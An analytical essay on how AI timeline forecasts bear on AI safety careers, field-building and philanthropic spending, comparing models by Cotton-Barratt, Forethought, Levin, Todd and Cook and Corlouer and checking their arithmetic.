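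A model of how fast donors should spend gives a more extreme result when applied to labour. Its author assumed a 20% annual return on capacity building, a median arrival date of 2050 and a starting capacity of 1% of what the problem needs. In the model's optimal plan, all labour goes to capacity building until 2050, and then about 30% of each decade's labour goes to research.

Taken literally, this plan means doing no research in the half of cases where AI arrives before 2050. The plan follows from the model's assumption that some amount of research makes AI safe, since a community with 1% of the necessary capacity has little chance of reaching that amount early. The model's author noticed that it wrongly treated labour as used up once spent, like money, when a researcher who works this year can work next year too. He changed it so that research labour shrank by only 3% a year. The model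 still recommended three decades of pure capacity building, then about 30% on research from 2050 to 2080, and almost nothing but capacity building after that. He wasn't sure that he had modelled the problem correctly. The result illustrates how far high returns and a distant date can push the answer, but it isn't a sound basis for planning.

### What ten years of experience is worth

For an individual, capacity mostly means skills, reputation and contacts, which careers advisers call *career capital*. Advocates of long plans often say that it can multiply a person's impact tenfold. The figure comes from an April 2025 comment by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, on a post by Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US. Todd wrote that investing in career capital, organisations or movements could give people about ten times more leverage, enough to offset the chance of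 being too late.

In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he went further, guessing that someone who had spent ten years working their way up to a really influential position in government could help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate.

A tenfold gain over ten years equals 26% growth a year. Under Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast, the chance of having ten years was only about 27%, so a guaranteed tenfold gain would be worth 2.7 times as much as acting now. But the gain isn't guaranteed, and Todd's comparison is with a person who succeeded. If a graduate who falls short achieves nothing extra, her chance of reaching the influential position must be better than one in three for the plan to break even. On Ord's timeline, a chance of a little under one in five is enough. A hundredfold gain would justify much worse odds. Both calculations somewhat undervalue the long plan because they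 ignore any good she does before reaching the position.

The careers of people who moved into AI early give some support to Todd's view. He says that 80,000 Hours made a small call for people to do this in 2015 or 2016, and that those who followed it now often hold senior positions in the main nonprofits, safety teams and governments. Todd himself stayed in effective altruism, which suited his skills better, partly because a general community could change causes if AI turned out not to matter. He almost wishes he had followed the advice. Those who did built their capacity by doing direct work, and had ten years to become senior.

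Todd advises younger people to aim at somewhat longer AI timelines, and established people, who have less room to grow, to concentrate on short ones. He says a person's ability rises over time while the leverage of work on AI falls, and that the best year to aim for is where the two lines cross. Strictly, it is the year when the percentage gain in ability no longer makes up for the percentage fall in leverage, which comes sooner for someone whose skills have stopped improving.

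### How long training takes

People who earned a doctorate in computer and information sciences at a US institution in 2024 took a median of 5.8 years from starting the doctoral programme, or 7.0 years from starting graduate school, according to NCSES's *Science and engineering research doctorate recipients*, a set of official US statistics. These figures cover only people who finished.

MATS is a research fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors. Its summer 2026 programme ran for 12 weeks. If the hazard is a constant 10% a year, a doctorate has to prepare someone about 1.8 times as well as the fellowship to be the better choice. At 30%, it has to prepare them about seven times as well.

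This comparison wrongly treats a doctoral student as doing nothing useful for almost six years. Elmore (2025) argues in *Enough about AI timelines* that people mistakenly expect their work not to count unless they complete it before the median date, when they should add up its effects along the way. In the comments, she says that people who come to PauseAI for careers advice often assume a PhD is out of the question. She thinks it can be a good position to work from, with some income, a source of authority, flexible hours and a campus full of students to organise. She did this herself at Harvard. A student whose thesis is safety research loses even less.

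Short programmes also take longer to produce results than their length suggests. In MATS's survey of its alumni in the third quarter of 2025, 36% of the 33 respondents from the latest cohorts had published something since the programme, and 18% had a paper at a top conference. Among the 20 respondents from the oldest cohorts in the comparison, the figures were 85% and 50%. The samples are small, and successful alumni were more likely to reply, perhaps especially those who had left long ago. But the pattern fits a delay of one to two years before research is published, several times the length of the programme.

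MATS reports that 80% of those who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded AI safety startups that are still active, but these figures have no comparison group. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort and about 120 received offers, and many people who can win a place would have done well without the programme. In the alumni survey, 32 respondents credited the programme with improving their skills and 30 with strengthening their CVs. A stronger CV helps the person who has it, but the field gains much less if it only changes which of two good candidates gets a job.

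People who already have useful skills can move faster. Todd says 80,000 Hours has seen many people make dramatic career changes within months, into operations, communications and policy as well as research. He warns that many of the jobs are very competitive, and suggests that people who get no offers spend a year or two learning a useful skill elsewhere.

New organisations can become influential sooner than Ord's examples imply. METR, whose study of Anthropic shifted many forecasts in November 2026, was founded in 2023. Apollo Research, whose founders include MATS alumni, started the same year and had about 19 full-time staff by 2025. These are some of the field's best-known successes, so three years is closer to the minimum time an organisation needs to become influential than to the average.

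### Will newcomers still be useful?

This assumes that trained people will have something to do. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work* doubts that, expecting that perhaps half the people who start seriously studying or working on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with frontier AI systems in research ability, because the systems will improve faster than the people do. The commenter expects Top-Expert-Dominating AI in 2028 and would already put less effort into attracting beginners.

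One reply is that very little of the impact of people in AI safety comes from their research, and that capable newcomers will use AI to improve their skills anyway. If the first claim is right, the objection applies mainly to research training. Training a novice who would need three years to become a good experimental researcher is a poor investment on a 2028 timeline, but someone who learns enough to advise a legislator could be useful within months.

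### Does fast growth dilute a field?

Ord warned in 2014 that growing too fast might fill a movement with noise, change its core values or make it more likely to collapse. The risk comes from having so many newcomers. At 40% growth a year, about half of a field's members have less than two years' experience, even if nobody leaves.

Falling quality lowers the effective growth rate. If headcount rises by 30% a year while average usefulness falls by 10%, capacity grows by 17% a year (1.3 × 0.9 = 1.17). At that rate, building is still worthwhile if the hazard is 10% a year, but only about breaks even at 15%. So falling quality weakens the case for growth most when timelines are already fairly short.

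MATS shows little sign yet of running out of good applicants, since it turns away about 19 in 20. A shortage of mentors is more likely to limit its growth. MATS is expanding from two cohorts a year to three, according to its autumn 2026 call for applications, and a recent cohort of about 120 fellows had about 100 mentors. Most of those mentors could be doing direct work instead. On a long timeline, mentoring is an excellent use of their time, because fellows become researchers and later mentors. With only a year left, the field would give up some of its best researchers' time and get mostly beginners' work in return.

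Training safety researchers can also speed up work on AI capabilities. MATS's 2024 alumni report listed three alumni working on capabilities, two of them on pretraining at Anthropic, according to a corrected version. That is a small number for a programme with hundreds of alumni, and one of the three described the job as covering alignment too. But anyone who thinks faster AI progress is the main danger should subtract such cases from the programme's benefits.

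A longer apprenticeship would reduce the dilution but delay the benefits. Kidd, writing on behalf of MATS, says it hopes to launch a one- to two-year residency. At a hazard of 10% a year, an extra 18 months has to make people about 17% more useful to be worthwhile. At 30%, it has to make them about 71% more useful, which is a large gain to expect from a programme for people who have already completed a fellowship.

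### Dividing effort across a community

One person usually has to choose between a slow project and a fast one, but a community can do both. Ord distinguishes *hedging* against early AI (giving it somewhat more attention than its probability alone would warrant) from *betting* on it (acting as if it will come early). He thinks governments, academics and civil society hedge far too little. He says people who already work on AI risk are hedging strongly and some may be betting, though he isn't sure because nobody can see the whole portfolio of work.

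As a simple model, suppose 100 people divide themselves between an early scenario with a 30% chance and a late one with a 70% chance, and each doubling of the people on a scenario adds the same amount of value. The best division is then in proportion to probability times leverage, the two quantities Forethought recommends weighing. If leverage is equal, 30 people should prepare for the early scenario. If effort counts twice as much there, 46 should. To justify putting 90 people on it, effort would have to count 21 times as much. If the chance of early arrival is 65%, the top of the AI Futures Project's range for 2027, effort would have to count only about five times as much. Justifying an almost complete focus on early AI therefore takes either very short timelines or a strong argument that early scenarios offer more leverage.

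Preparing for early AI first makes sense when the work for later scenarios can wait, but slow projects can't. If AI is equally likely to arrive in five years or in ten, a research field that takes eight years to mature has to start within the next two to be ready for the later date. Someone who spends the first five years on the early scenario will be too late to build that field in time. The people best placed to start now are often those who can contribute least in the short run, such as first-year students.

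Ord recommends that people building capacity for a late arrival of AI be less excited about plans tailored to today's world and more open to approaches that would fail in it. By 2035 the United States will be in the presidential term after next. Different companies may lead the industry, export controls may have pushed China into building a strong chip industry of its own, and unemployment may have changed what voters will accept. A network of contacts in the current White House is valuable if AI arrives in 2028 but could be nearly worthless seven years later, while a trained economist or a well-run institute would probably still be useful.

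A late arrival could also hurt the community's reputation. Ord worries that if many years pass without the dramatic effects people warned of, the public may treat their ideas as discredited, so he wants people to be more careful about claims that would look foolish if AI came late. Someone who tells every official that 2027 is the last chance may get attention this year, but will find it harder to recruit, raise money or get a meeting in 2030 if AI still hasn't arrived.

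## Whether effort counts for more if AI comes soon

Even a person who expects AI to arrive late may do more good by preparing for it to arrive early. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives within three years and an 80% chance that it takes longer. If a year of her work would do equal good in both cases, she should prepare for the late one. But if hardly anyone will have worked on her problem by the early date, her year might do five times as much good there, and the unlikely scenario becomes the better one to work on. The quantity to compare is:

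probability of a scenario × leverage in that scenario

If the odds are four to one against AI arriving early, leverage has to be more than four times as high in the early scenario to change her plans. Delaney observes in *What timelines to act on* that people have paid far more attention to the probabilities than to the leverage. The few published estimates of leverage are mostly guesses, and they differ on which scenario has more of it.

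### Why a neglected problem repays extra work

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) presents two models of leverage. Both use a result from Cotton-Barratt's earlier essay on problems of unknown difficulty.

Suppose a problem has a fixed difficulty D, so that people solve it once they have put in D years of work and not before. Nobody knows D, even to the nearest factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt makes this more exact by requiring that no tenfold range has more than a 30% chance of containing D. He then spreads the probability evenly over orders of magnitude, from a lowest plausible difficulty x to a highest plausible difficulty y. With z years of work, the chance of success is:

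ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

The chance that one more year makes the difference is the slope of that curve:

1 / (z × ln(y/x))

For example, suppose a safety problem could take from 100 to 1,000,000 researcher-years. Each tenfold increase in total effort adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, and each doubling adds about 7.5. If the field will put in 1,000 researcher-years altogether, one extra year has about a 1 in 9,200 chance of being decisive. If it will put in 10,000, the chance is about 1 in 92,000. The value of an extra year is therefore inversely proportional to total effort.

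Total effort here means all the work people will do before the deadline, including work nobody has started yet. An early deadline leaves less time for that work, so each year of work is worth more.

In a follow-up essay, Cotton-Barratt extended the analysis from single problems to whole areas of research, such as AI safety. The approximation fails when people know something about how difficult the work is. If a task requires 3,000 years of routine engineering and the early scenario will get only 1,000 years of work, an extra year in that scenario achieves nothing. If a slow, repetitive method is sure to work after 100,000 years of effort, the chance of success jumps as the total approaches that figure, so an extra year may achieve more in the better-resourced scenario.

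### Two models that disagree

In the 2015 paper, Cotton-Barratt called AI "soon" if roughly human-level AI arrived within 20 years, and "later" if it arrived 20 to 70 years away. His first model covers the direct value of work and assumes that work done today has no effect on how much others do:

value of early work / value of late work = (p_early / p_late) × (n_early / n_late) × (r_late / r_early)

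Here p is the probability of the scenario, r is the total work it will have received by its deadline, and n is how relevant today's work will turn out to be, which accounts for nearsightedness. The ratio of r is inverted because extra work is worth less in a scenario that will receive more of it.

His growth model makes the opposite assumption, that work attracts more work. If people have already put 100 years into a problem, one more year makes the total 1% larger. If the total then grows exponentially, it will still be 1% larger at the deadline, whenever that comes. With logarithmic returns, a 1% increase always adds the same chance of success, about 0.1 percentage points in the example above. The date therefore drops out, and what matters is how much work each problem has received so far, written h:

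value of early work / value of late work = (p_early / p_late) × (h_late / h_early)

For the inputs, he asked a handful of colleagues at the institute.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, early to late | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of work done now, early to late | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work by the deadline, late to early | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
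| Work done so far, late to early | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

In the direct model, the medians give 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3. An extra year on the early scenario was therefore worth more than three times as much as one on the late scenario, even though his colleagues thought the early scenario much less likely. In the growth model, they give 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66, so work on the late scenario was worth about 1.5 times as much as work on the early one.

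Only the probability estimates followed a discussion, and individual answers varied enormously. Combining the lowest estimates gives 0.12 in the direct model and 0.17 in the growth model, while combining the highest gives 153 and 17. No one person necessarily gave all the lowest or all the highest estimates, but Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that swapping one colleague's numbers for another's could reverse the conclusion. He also warned that the results depended heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns.

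He built the models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. If it does, work on one scenario isn't several orders of magnitude more valuable than work on the other, and an unusually good project aimed at one will often be worth more than an ordinary project aimed at the other. He also concluded that work for late scenarios was useful mainly because it attracted more people, so anyone doing it should choose projects with that in mind. For example, a survey paper that draws in ten new researchers might be worth more than a technically better paper that nobody follows up.

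Cotton-Barratt suspected that people neglected early scenarios partly out of embarrassment. If someone correctly gives early AI a 1% chance, 99 times out of 100 it won't come early, and the chance will look like zero in hindsight. It is hard to ask anyone to spend twenty years on work that will probably look like a waste.

### What the models imply in 2026

Cotton-Barratt used 2035 as the cut-off for "soon". The Metaculus median from early 2026 was 2033, so by that forecast the early scenario is now more likely. Both of his models would therefore favour it, but that doesn't help someone choosing between a plan for 2028 and a plan for 2036. He said the cut-off was somewhat arbitrary and that anyone could move it without changing the structure of the models.

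Suppose work done now is equally relevant to both scenarios, and that total effort grows at a rate g each year. If the late scenario comes T years after the early one, it will have received (1 + g)^T times as much work. The direct model favours the early scenario whenever this multiple is larger than the odds against early arrival. The table uses the AI safety field's growth rates of 21% a year for technical staff and 40% for all staff.

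| Chance of early arrival | Gap needed at 21% growth | Gap needed at 40% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.5 years | 6.5 years |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 4.1 years |
| 28% | 5.0 years | 2.8 years |

Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast gave 28% for arrival before January 2029. For him, direct work on the early scenario was the better choice if late AI would typically come at least three to five years after early AI. Ord's chance of arrival within three years was about 10%, but his median was 2038, so on his timeline the typical gap is more than ten years. Even on his relatively late forecast, the direct model leaves the two scenarios close at the lower growth rate and favours the early one at the higher rate. (The model strictly requires the average of 1/total effort across all the late dates. This gives extra weight to late scenarios that come soon after the cut-off, which makes the early scenario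 look a little worse than the table suggests.)

The growth model's result has probably shifted the other way since 2015. His colleagues' median estimate was that the late scenario had received three times as much work as the early one. If Ord is right that people who already work on AI risk lean strongly towards early arrival, the ratio of late to early work could now be 1 or lower. With a ratio of 1 and Kokotajlo's odds, field-building for late AI would be worth about 2.6 times as much as field-building for early AI. So short timelines can favour direct work on early AI without favouring recruitment for it.

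### Five hundred people and two deadlines

The models compare one extra year of work in each scenario. A planner who controls a whole workforce also has to decide what order to do things in. Suppose she has 500 people, nobody else will ever work on the problem, and AI is equally likely to arrive in exactly 10 years or exactly 20.

If AI doesn't arrive by the first date, all 500 people can then work on preparing for the second. The two scenarios therefore get equal work only if all 500 spend the first decade on the early one.

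With logarithmic returns, this is also the best plan. If p is the chance of early arrival and a is the share of people who work on it during the first decade, the expected value depends on:

p × ln(a) + (1 − p) × ln(2 − a)

This is highest when a = 2p. A scenario with a 30% chance should therefore get 60% of the first decade's work, even if a year of work has no other advantage in that scenario. If the workforce doubles in the second decade, the best share rises to 3p, or 90%. If instead the second deadline comes only four years after the first, the best share falls to 1.4p, or 42%.

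All this assumes that work for the late scenario can wait. If that scenario needs a research field that takes fifteen years to mature, the planner has to assign some people to it from the start, even when the two scenarios are equally likely and the formula would put all 500 people on the early one.

### The value of the future without a takeover

Cotton-Barratt's models measure the chance of solving a problem. Forethought's January 2026 note on leverage, by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, also asks how good the future would be if people did solve it. It separates two kinds of impact:

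- **Takeover impact** is the reduction in the risk of an AI takeover, multiplied by the value of the future without a takeover.
- **Trajectory impact** is the improvement in the value of the future without a takeover, multiplied by the chance of avoiding one. Examples include preventing a group of people from using AI to stage a coup, and improving how societies reason about difficult questions.

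Suppose there is a 70% chance of avoiding a takeover, and that a future without one would be worth 50 on a scale where a takeover is worth 0 and the best future is worth 100. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point adds 0.5 to the expected value. Making the future without a takeover one unit better adds 0.7. Progress on either problem makes work on the other more valuable.

Taylor and MacAskill compare three dates for the full automation of AI research and development: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They assume that nearly all the value lies in reaching a future close to the best possible, and estimate the chance of reaching one by multiplying four probabilities. Each probability is conditional on no takeover and on the earlier factors having gone well.

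| Condition | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly all resources | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| No other major catastrophe, such as war or an engineered pandemic | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values hold power | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16.0% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
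| People reflect well on their values and bargain successfully with each other | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
| Result as printed | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

Taylor multiplies her four factors for 2045 and gets 0.14, but the product is about 0.157. On her inputs, the future is worth about 75% more if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2045, not the 93% given in her note. Her ranking of the three dates doesn't change.

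Both authors rate 2035 highest. If automation comes in 2027, they worry most about a small group seizing power. Taylor gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that no rival could resist it, and a 22% risk of a coup if it does. She gives China a 10% chance of such an advantage, and a 50% risk of extreme concentration of power if it gains one. Together these risks come to about 24%, and subtracting that from 100% gives her 76%. She thinks China's chance rises to 50% by 2045, and both authors rate late arrival lower mainly because of the growing influence of authoritarian governments.

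Preventing a takeover is worth about 1.3 times as much if automation comes in 2035 as if it comes in 2027 on Taylor's figures, and 1.5 times as much on MacAskill's. A researcher who could cut the risk by one percentage point if automation came in 2035 would therefore have more leverage in the 2027 case only if she could cut the risk there by more than 1.3 or 1.5 points. If she also thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, she would need to cut it by more than about 2.6 or 3.1 points.

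These numbers deserve little weight. MacAskill and Taylor describe most of their inputs as guesses, and say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have led them to rate short timelines highest. They initially expected the future to be best on long timelines. MacAskill's results for 2027 and 2035 are about a fifth to a quarter of Taylor's, largely because he has a much stricter idea of good enough values. Their agreement on the ranking is weak evidence because they wrote the note together and share several arguments. Reducing takeover risk is worth less in a world that would make poor use of surviving. This conceptual point holds without the estimates, and both authors think it matters more.

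### Different dates for different workers

Forethought recommends different target dates for different people, even if they all have the same forecast.

Researchers and policy staff who work on takeover risk and already know the field well should concentrate on short timelines. If AI comes soon, such people will be scarce because there won't be time to train more. By 2035, many governments and philanthropists may also be working on the problem, and the risk may be lower anyway, which limits how much of it anyone can remove.

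Funders working on the same risk should focus on timelines closer to 2035. The authors doubt that anyone could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars on a 2027 timeline. If the transition is slower, funders might be able to pay for large numbers of human-level AI researchers while people can still control them.

People working to improve how the future goes if AI doesn't take over should tentatively plan for AI arriving around 2045. A takeover is probably less likely if AI comes late, partly because slower progress would give people more time to use weaker, trusted systems to supervise stronger ones. Their work would then have a better chance of mattering.

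The advice about 2045 is the least secure of the three. If s is the chance of avoiding a takeover on short timelines, waiting for a safer world can multiply trajectory impact by at most 1/s, because the chance can't exceed 100%. If someone puts s at 70%, she gains at most a factor of 1.43, and a 30% fall in her ability to influence events would cancel it. The note gives reasons to expect a fall. Many people in AI safety now work at the leading companies or collaborate with them, and they would probably have less access to a government project or to companies in China. The advice makes more sense for a pessimist who puts s at 20%, because the possible gain is then a factor of five.

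Growth in resources could offset some of this lost influence. The note gives the effective altruism community's historical growth rate as 10–25% a year. If the community kept growing at that rate and its members kept the same aims, its resources would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027.

### When a master's degree stops being worth it

The two-year master's degree in the example from the blog Multiplier narrowly wins if a planner considers only when transformative AI might arrive. Trevor Levin, who devised the example, argues in *Timelines to what?* (2026) that planners should ask when people will make the most important decisions. He uses Ryan Greenblatt's rough figures, which place only 15% of decision importance before 2029. Even if AI has fully automated AI research and development by then, many important decisions would remain, including how to avoid extinction and what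 to do with AI's capabilities afterwards.

Levin then multiplies each period's importance by an estimate of leverage and scales the results to add up to 100%. He calls this the DIAL distribution, for "decision importance, adjusted for leverage".

| Period | Decision importance | Leverage multiplier | Product | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
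| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13 | 13% |

A simplified version of his calculation shows why the answer changes. The student gives up two years of work, 2027 and 2028, to be 1.4 times as effective from 2029 to 2036. If only decision importance counts, the degree is worth 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63, and going straight to work is worth 15 + 25 + 20 = 60. The multipliers raise the value of work in 2027 and 2028 from 15 to 45, which makes going straight to work worth 90. The degree is still worth 63 because its benefit starts in 2029.

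This slightly overstates the case against the degree, because some of the decisions before 2029 will happen before the course begins in January 2027. If a fifth of them do, going straight to work is still ahead by 81 to 63.

The conclusion therefore depends on the multipliers of 3, 1, 1 and 1/3, which have a weak basis. Levin adapted them from the median answers to a slightly different question in Coefficient Giving's 2024 internal survey. He says the figures could be completely wrong, though he thinks there are about as many good arguments for raising them as for lowering them. They may also be out of date, because people in 2024 had more than four years to affect what happened before 2029, while someone starting work in January 2027 has only two.

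Levin doesn't conclude that everyone should skip graduate school, and he isn't sure the field's current division of effort differs much from what his figures imply. He considers a master's degree fairly flexible, because it remains useful if AI doesn't come early. Research aimed at AI in 2040 is riskier, because many more people will probably be working on the problem by then and today's researchers have to guess what the technology will look like.

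### Greenblatt's case for early scenarios

Levin bases the higher multiplier for early AI on two arguments from Greenblatt. The first is that the problem is more neglected if AI comes soon. If AI takes longer, world leaders and many others will start working on it, and existing projects will have time to produce results. The second is that the problem is more tractable on short timelines, because people already know roughly which companies and countries will build powerful AI, which methods they will use and which politicians will be in office, so they can target their work more precisely.

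Both arguments have counterparts in the direct-work model, where neglect is the ratio of total effort and tractability is the ratio of relevance. The argument from tractability is weaker over the long run. If AI comes in 2036, people in 2034 will know as much about it as people today know about AI in 2028. Knowing more about early AI is a reason to do direct work on it now and on late AI later, but it doesn't show that late scenarios will be harder to influence once they are near.

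Greenblatt gives other reasons too. He thinks people reason better about concrete, nearby situations. He also expects work aimed at short timelines to help if AI comes late more often than work aimed at long timelines helps if AI comes soon. For instance, a method for monitoring today's models gives researchers experience they can apply to later ones, while a plan for a government AI project in 2040 would be little help if AI comes in 2028.

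He also argues that short timelines are riskier, and that most kinds of work have more leverage in riskier situations. He says this depends on his views about how large the risk is. Suppose the chance of survival, s, rises with effort along a standard logistic (S-shaped) curve. The gain from a little more effort is then proportional to s × (1 − s), which is largest when s is 50%.

| Survival chance if AI comes early | If AI comes late | Leverage, early to late |
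|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 50% | 0.6 |
| 5% | 50% | 0.2 |

An optimist who thinks late AI will probably go well should therefore worry about the early scenarios, where there is more left to fix. If someone instead thinks early AI is almost certainly fatal, they should prepare for late arrival, where extra work might change the outcome. Delaney lists both arguments and adds that for someone with a low overall estimate of the risk, the typical disaster might happen at the 20th percentile of their AI timeline, well before their median.

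Delaney thinks the arguments for focusing on early scenarios are slightly stronger, and tentatively suggests planning for the 30th percentile. In Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast, that percentile was early 2029, about a year before his median. Delaney calls his own suggestion very simplistic, since in theory people should weigh their impact at every possible date. He also thinks staff at AI companies should plan for earlier dates and secondary-school students for later ones, even if the two groups agree about the probabilities.

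The counterargument Greenblatt finds most persuasive is that a lot of work should go towards making the future better instead of just preventing a takeover, and that this work has more leverage if AI comes late. He doesn't currently accept either claim, but says he is very uncertain. Forethought's note accepts a version of the second claim. Much of the disagreement between Greenblatt and the note is therefore about how much a better future is worth compared with a lower risk of takeover.

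### Which inputs reverse the answer

Small changes to some inputs would reverse the choice, while others could change a great deal without affecting it. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time and keeping the rest at their published values.

| Calculation | Published input | Value at which the answer reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-work model, which favours early AI | Late AI gets 10 times as much total work | Below 3 times |
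| The same model | Work done now is 1.5 times as relevant to early AI | Below 0.45 times |
| Growth model, which favours late AI | Late AI has received 3 times as much work so far | Above 4.5 times |
| The same model | Early AI is 0.22 times as likely as late AI | Above 0.33 times |
| Levin's example, which favours skipping the degree | Work before 2029 counts 3 times as much | Below 1.2 times |
| The same example | The degree makes her 40% more effective | Above 100% |

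In the direct-work model, only the estimates of total work vary enough to reverse the result on their own. None of the estimates of probability or relevance was low enough to do so, but one of Cotton-Barratt's five colleagues put the total-work ratio at 1.4, below the threshold of 3. In the growth model, two of the five estimates of past work were above 4.5.

Given Levin's other figures, any multiplier above 1.2 for work before 2029 would make the degree a mistake, well below the 3 he uses. The result is more sensitive to his assumption that a student achieves nothing while studying. If she kept up 60% of her usual output, the two options would tie. The degree would also win if less than about 7% of decision importance fell before 2029, with the difference going to the years from then to 2036.

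AI may do much of the later work. If people can hire and control AI researchers for several years, the late scenario might receive 100 times as much effort as the early one, instead of 10 times. The direct-work model would then favour early AI by a factor of 33. A human researcher's hour would add very little to that total, but money to hire the AI researchers could still be scarce. A researcher and a donor who agree about every probability might therefore be right to plan for different years.

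## How fast funders should spend

A donor can save money for later, but a researcher who does nothing useful in 2027 can't get that year of work back. If the donor leaves $1 million in the stock market that year and earns 7%, she has $1.07 million to give away in 2028 and has had another year to learn which projects work. But money that is still invested when transformative AI arrives may buy nothing useful. She therefore has to decide what share to spend each year, and published answers range from 0% to about 35%.

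### Patient philanthropy

The economist Philip Trammell is the best-known advocate of *patient philanthropy*, which means investing money now to give away more much later. In the interview *How becoming a 'patient philanthropist' could allow you to do far more* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), he gives two main reasons to wait, which are that investments grow and that later donors will know more. At 7% a year, a dollar becomes $7.60 after 30 years and about $870 after a century.

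*Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) models funders who support the same public good but differ in how strongly they prefer early results. In the simplest version, the impatient funders pay for everything at first and the patient ones spend only later. If others already fund a project this year, a patient funder can do more by investing the money and funding the project in later years that the others neglect.

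Critics reply that recipients can invest too. In *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, Bouchard (2025) imagines giving $10 billion to poor people who put it in an index fund and earn the same 7%. This objection matters less for AI safety, where donors mostly pay for work that somebody has to do at a particular time.

A possible early deadline is a stronger reason not to wait. As with a growing community, waiting is better only if growth outpaces the hazard rate, here the yearly chance that transformative AI arrives. With a 7% return, the hazard has to be below about 6.5%. Ord's one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years is a hazard of about 4.4% a year, so waiting is still slightly better. Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast implies a hazard of 10–15%, which makes spending now better. This rough test assumes that a dollar buys as much later as it does now, and that it is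 worth nothing once AI arrives.

Tristan Cook, who has modelled the problem in detail, says in *Being specific about empirical beliefs that push for more patience* that AI timelines are his main reason for rejecting a more patient approach. If he thought AGI had less than a 50% chance of arriving this century, he would almost certainly want the community to spend less now.

### A model that spends slowly

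The model that recommended decades of pure capacity building for labour was originally about money. In it, donors start with a fixed amount of capital. Once a decade they choose how much to spend on AI safety research, and they invest the rest. They don't know when AGI will arrive or how much research would make it safe. Both quantities follow log-normal distributions, which have long upper tails, so a median of 30 years still leaves some chance of a 300-year wait.

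If the donors have paid for enough research by the time AGI arrives, their benefit equals the logarithm of their remaining money, which they can then spend on whatever seems best. If they haven't, everyone dies and the benefit is zero.

| Median date of AGI | Best spending rate |
|---|---|
| 10 years away | 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% if AGI has not arrived |
| 2050 | A peak of about 3% a year |
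| 100 years away | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

Shorter timelines raise the best spending rate, but even a ten-year median timeline doesn't raise it above 5%. A fund that earned 7% and spent 5% would still grow. The model's author called it a toy model and concluded only that the link between timelines and spending isn't an arithmetical mistake.

### Research, influence and the chance of success

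*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) found much higher spending rates. Its model assumes a single funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk, estimated at $4 billion, and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. The model has five steps.

1. **Money (M)** grows at a rate r and falls with spending on research, x_R, and on influence, x_I. Growth starts at 20% a year and declines towards 8.5%.
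2. **Research (R)** includes technical knowledge and skilled researchers. Each year's spending adds x_R^0.3, so doubling the budget produces only 23% more research. About 3% of the stock goes out of date each year.
3. **Influence (I)** means control over how companies develop AGI. Doubling the budget produces only 15% more of it. Half of it disappears in 2.8 years, because the companies a funder has influence over may fall behind. It also becomes more expensive as competitors arrive. In 2022, a dollar bought 60% as much influence as in 2015, and the figure eventually falls to 2%.
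4. **Preparedness (S)** combines research and influence. The user chooses how far one can replace the other.
5. **The chance of success** is an S-shaped function of preparedness, 1 / (1 + exp(−l × (S − S₀))), where S₀ is the preparedness that gives even odds and l sets how steep the curve is.

The computer then searches for the spending plan with the highest average chance of success across all possible arrival dates, with a discount of 2% a year for other catastrophes, but it doesn't always find the best one. Cook says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each of the roughly 40 inputs, and sometimes only five.

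Cook and Corlouer ran the model for three medians and three levels of difficulty. The chance of success if AGI arrives immediately is 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case. The table shows average yearly spending from 2022 to 2030 as a share of the funder's capital.

| Difficulty | 2030 median | 2040 median | 2050 median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
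| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6% or 8% | 5%, 6.5% or 9% |

The last row has several figures because Cook and Corlouer give different ones in different places. One passage gives a higher spending rate in the hard case for a 2050 median than for a 2040 one, which reverses their general trend. The only safe conclusion is that both rates are in single digits.

Difficulty has opposite effects on spending at the two ends of the table. The chance of success rises slowly at first, then steeply once preparedness reaches the middle of the curve. If the problem is hard and AGI is far off, the funder saves until she can afford to reach the steep part. If the problem is hard and AGI is close, she doesn't have time to save, so she spends heavily at once.

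Cook and Corlouer also compared the best plan with spending a constant 4% a year. With a 2030 median, the best plan's chance of success is 38–39% higher in relative terms in the easy and medium cases. With a 2050 median and a hard problem, it is only 1.6% higher, so the spending rate hardly matters there. For medium difficulty and a 2040 median, they put the gain at around 30% in one place, but their results give 14.9%.

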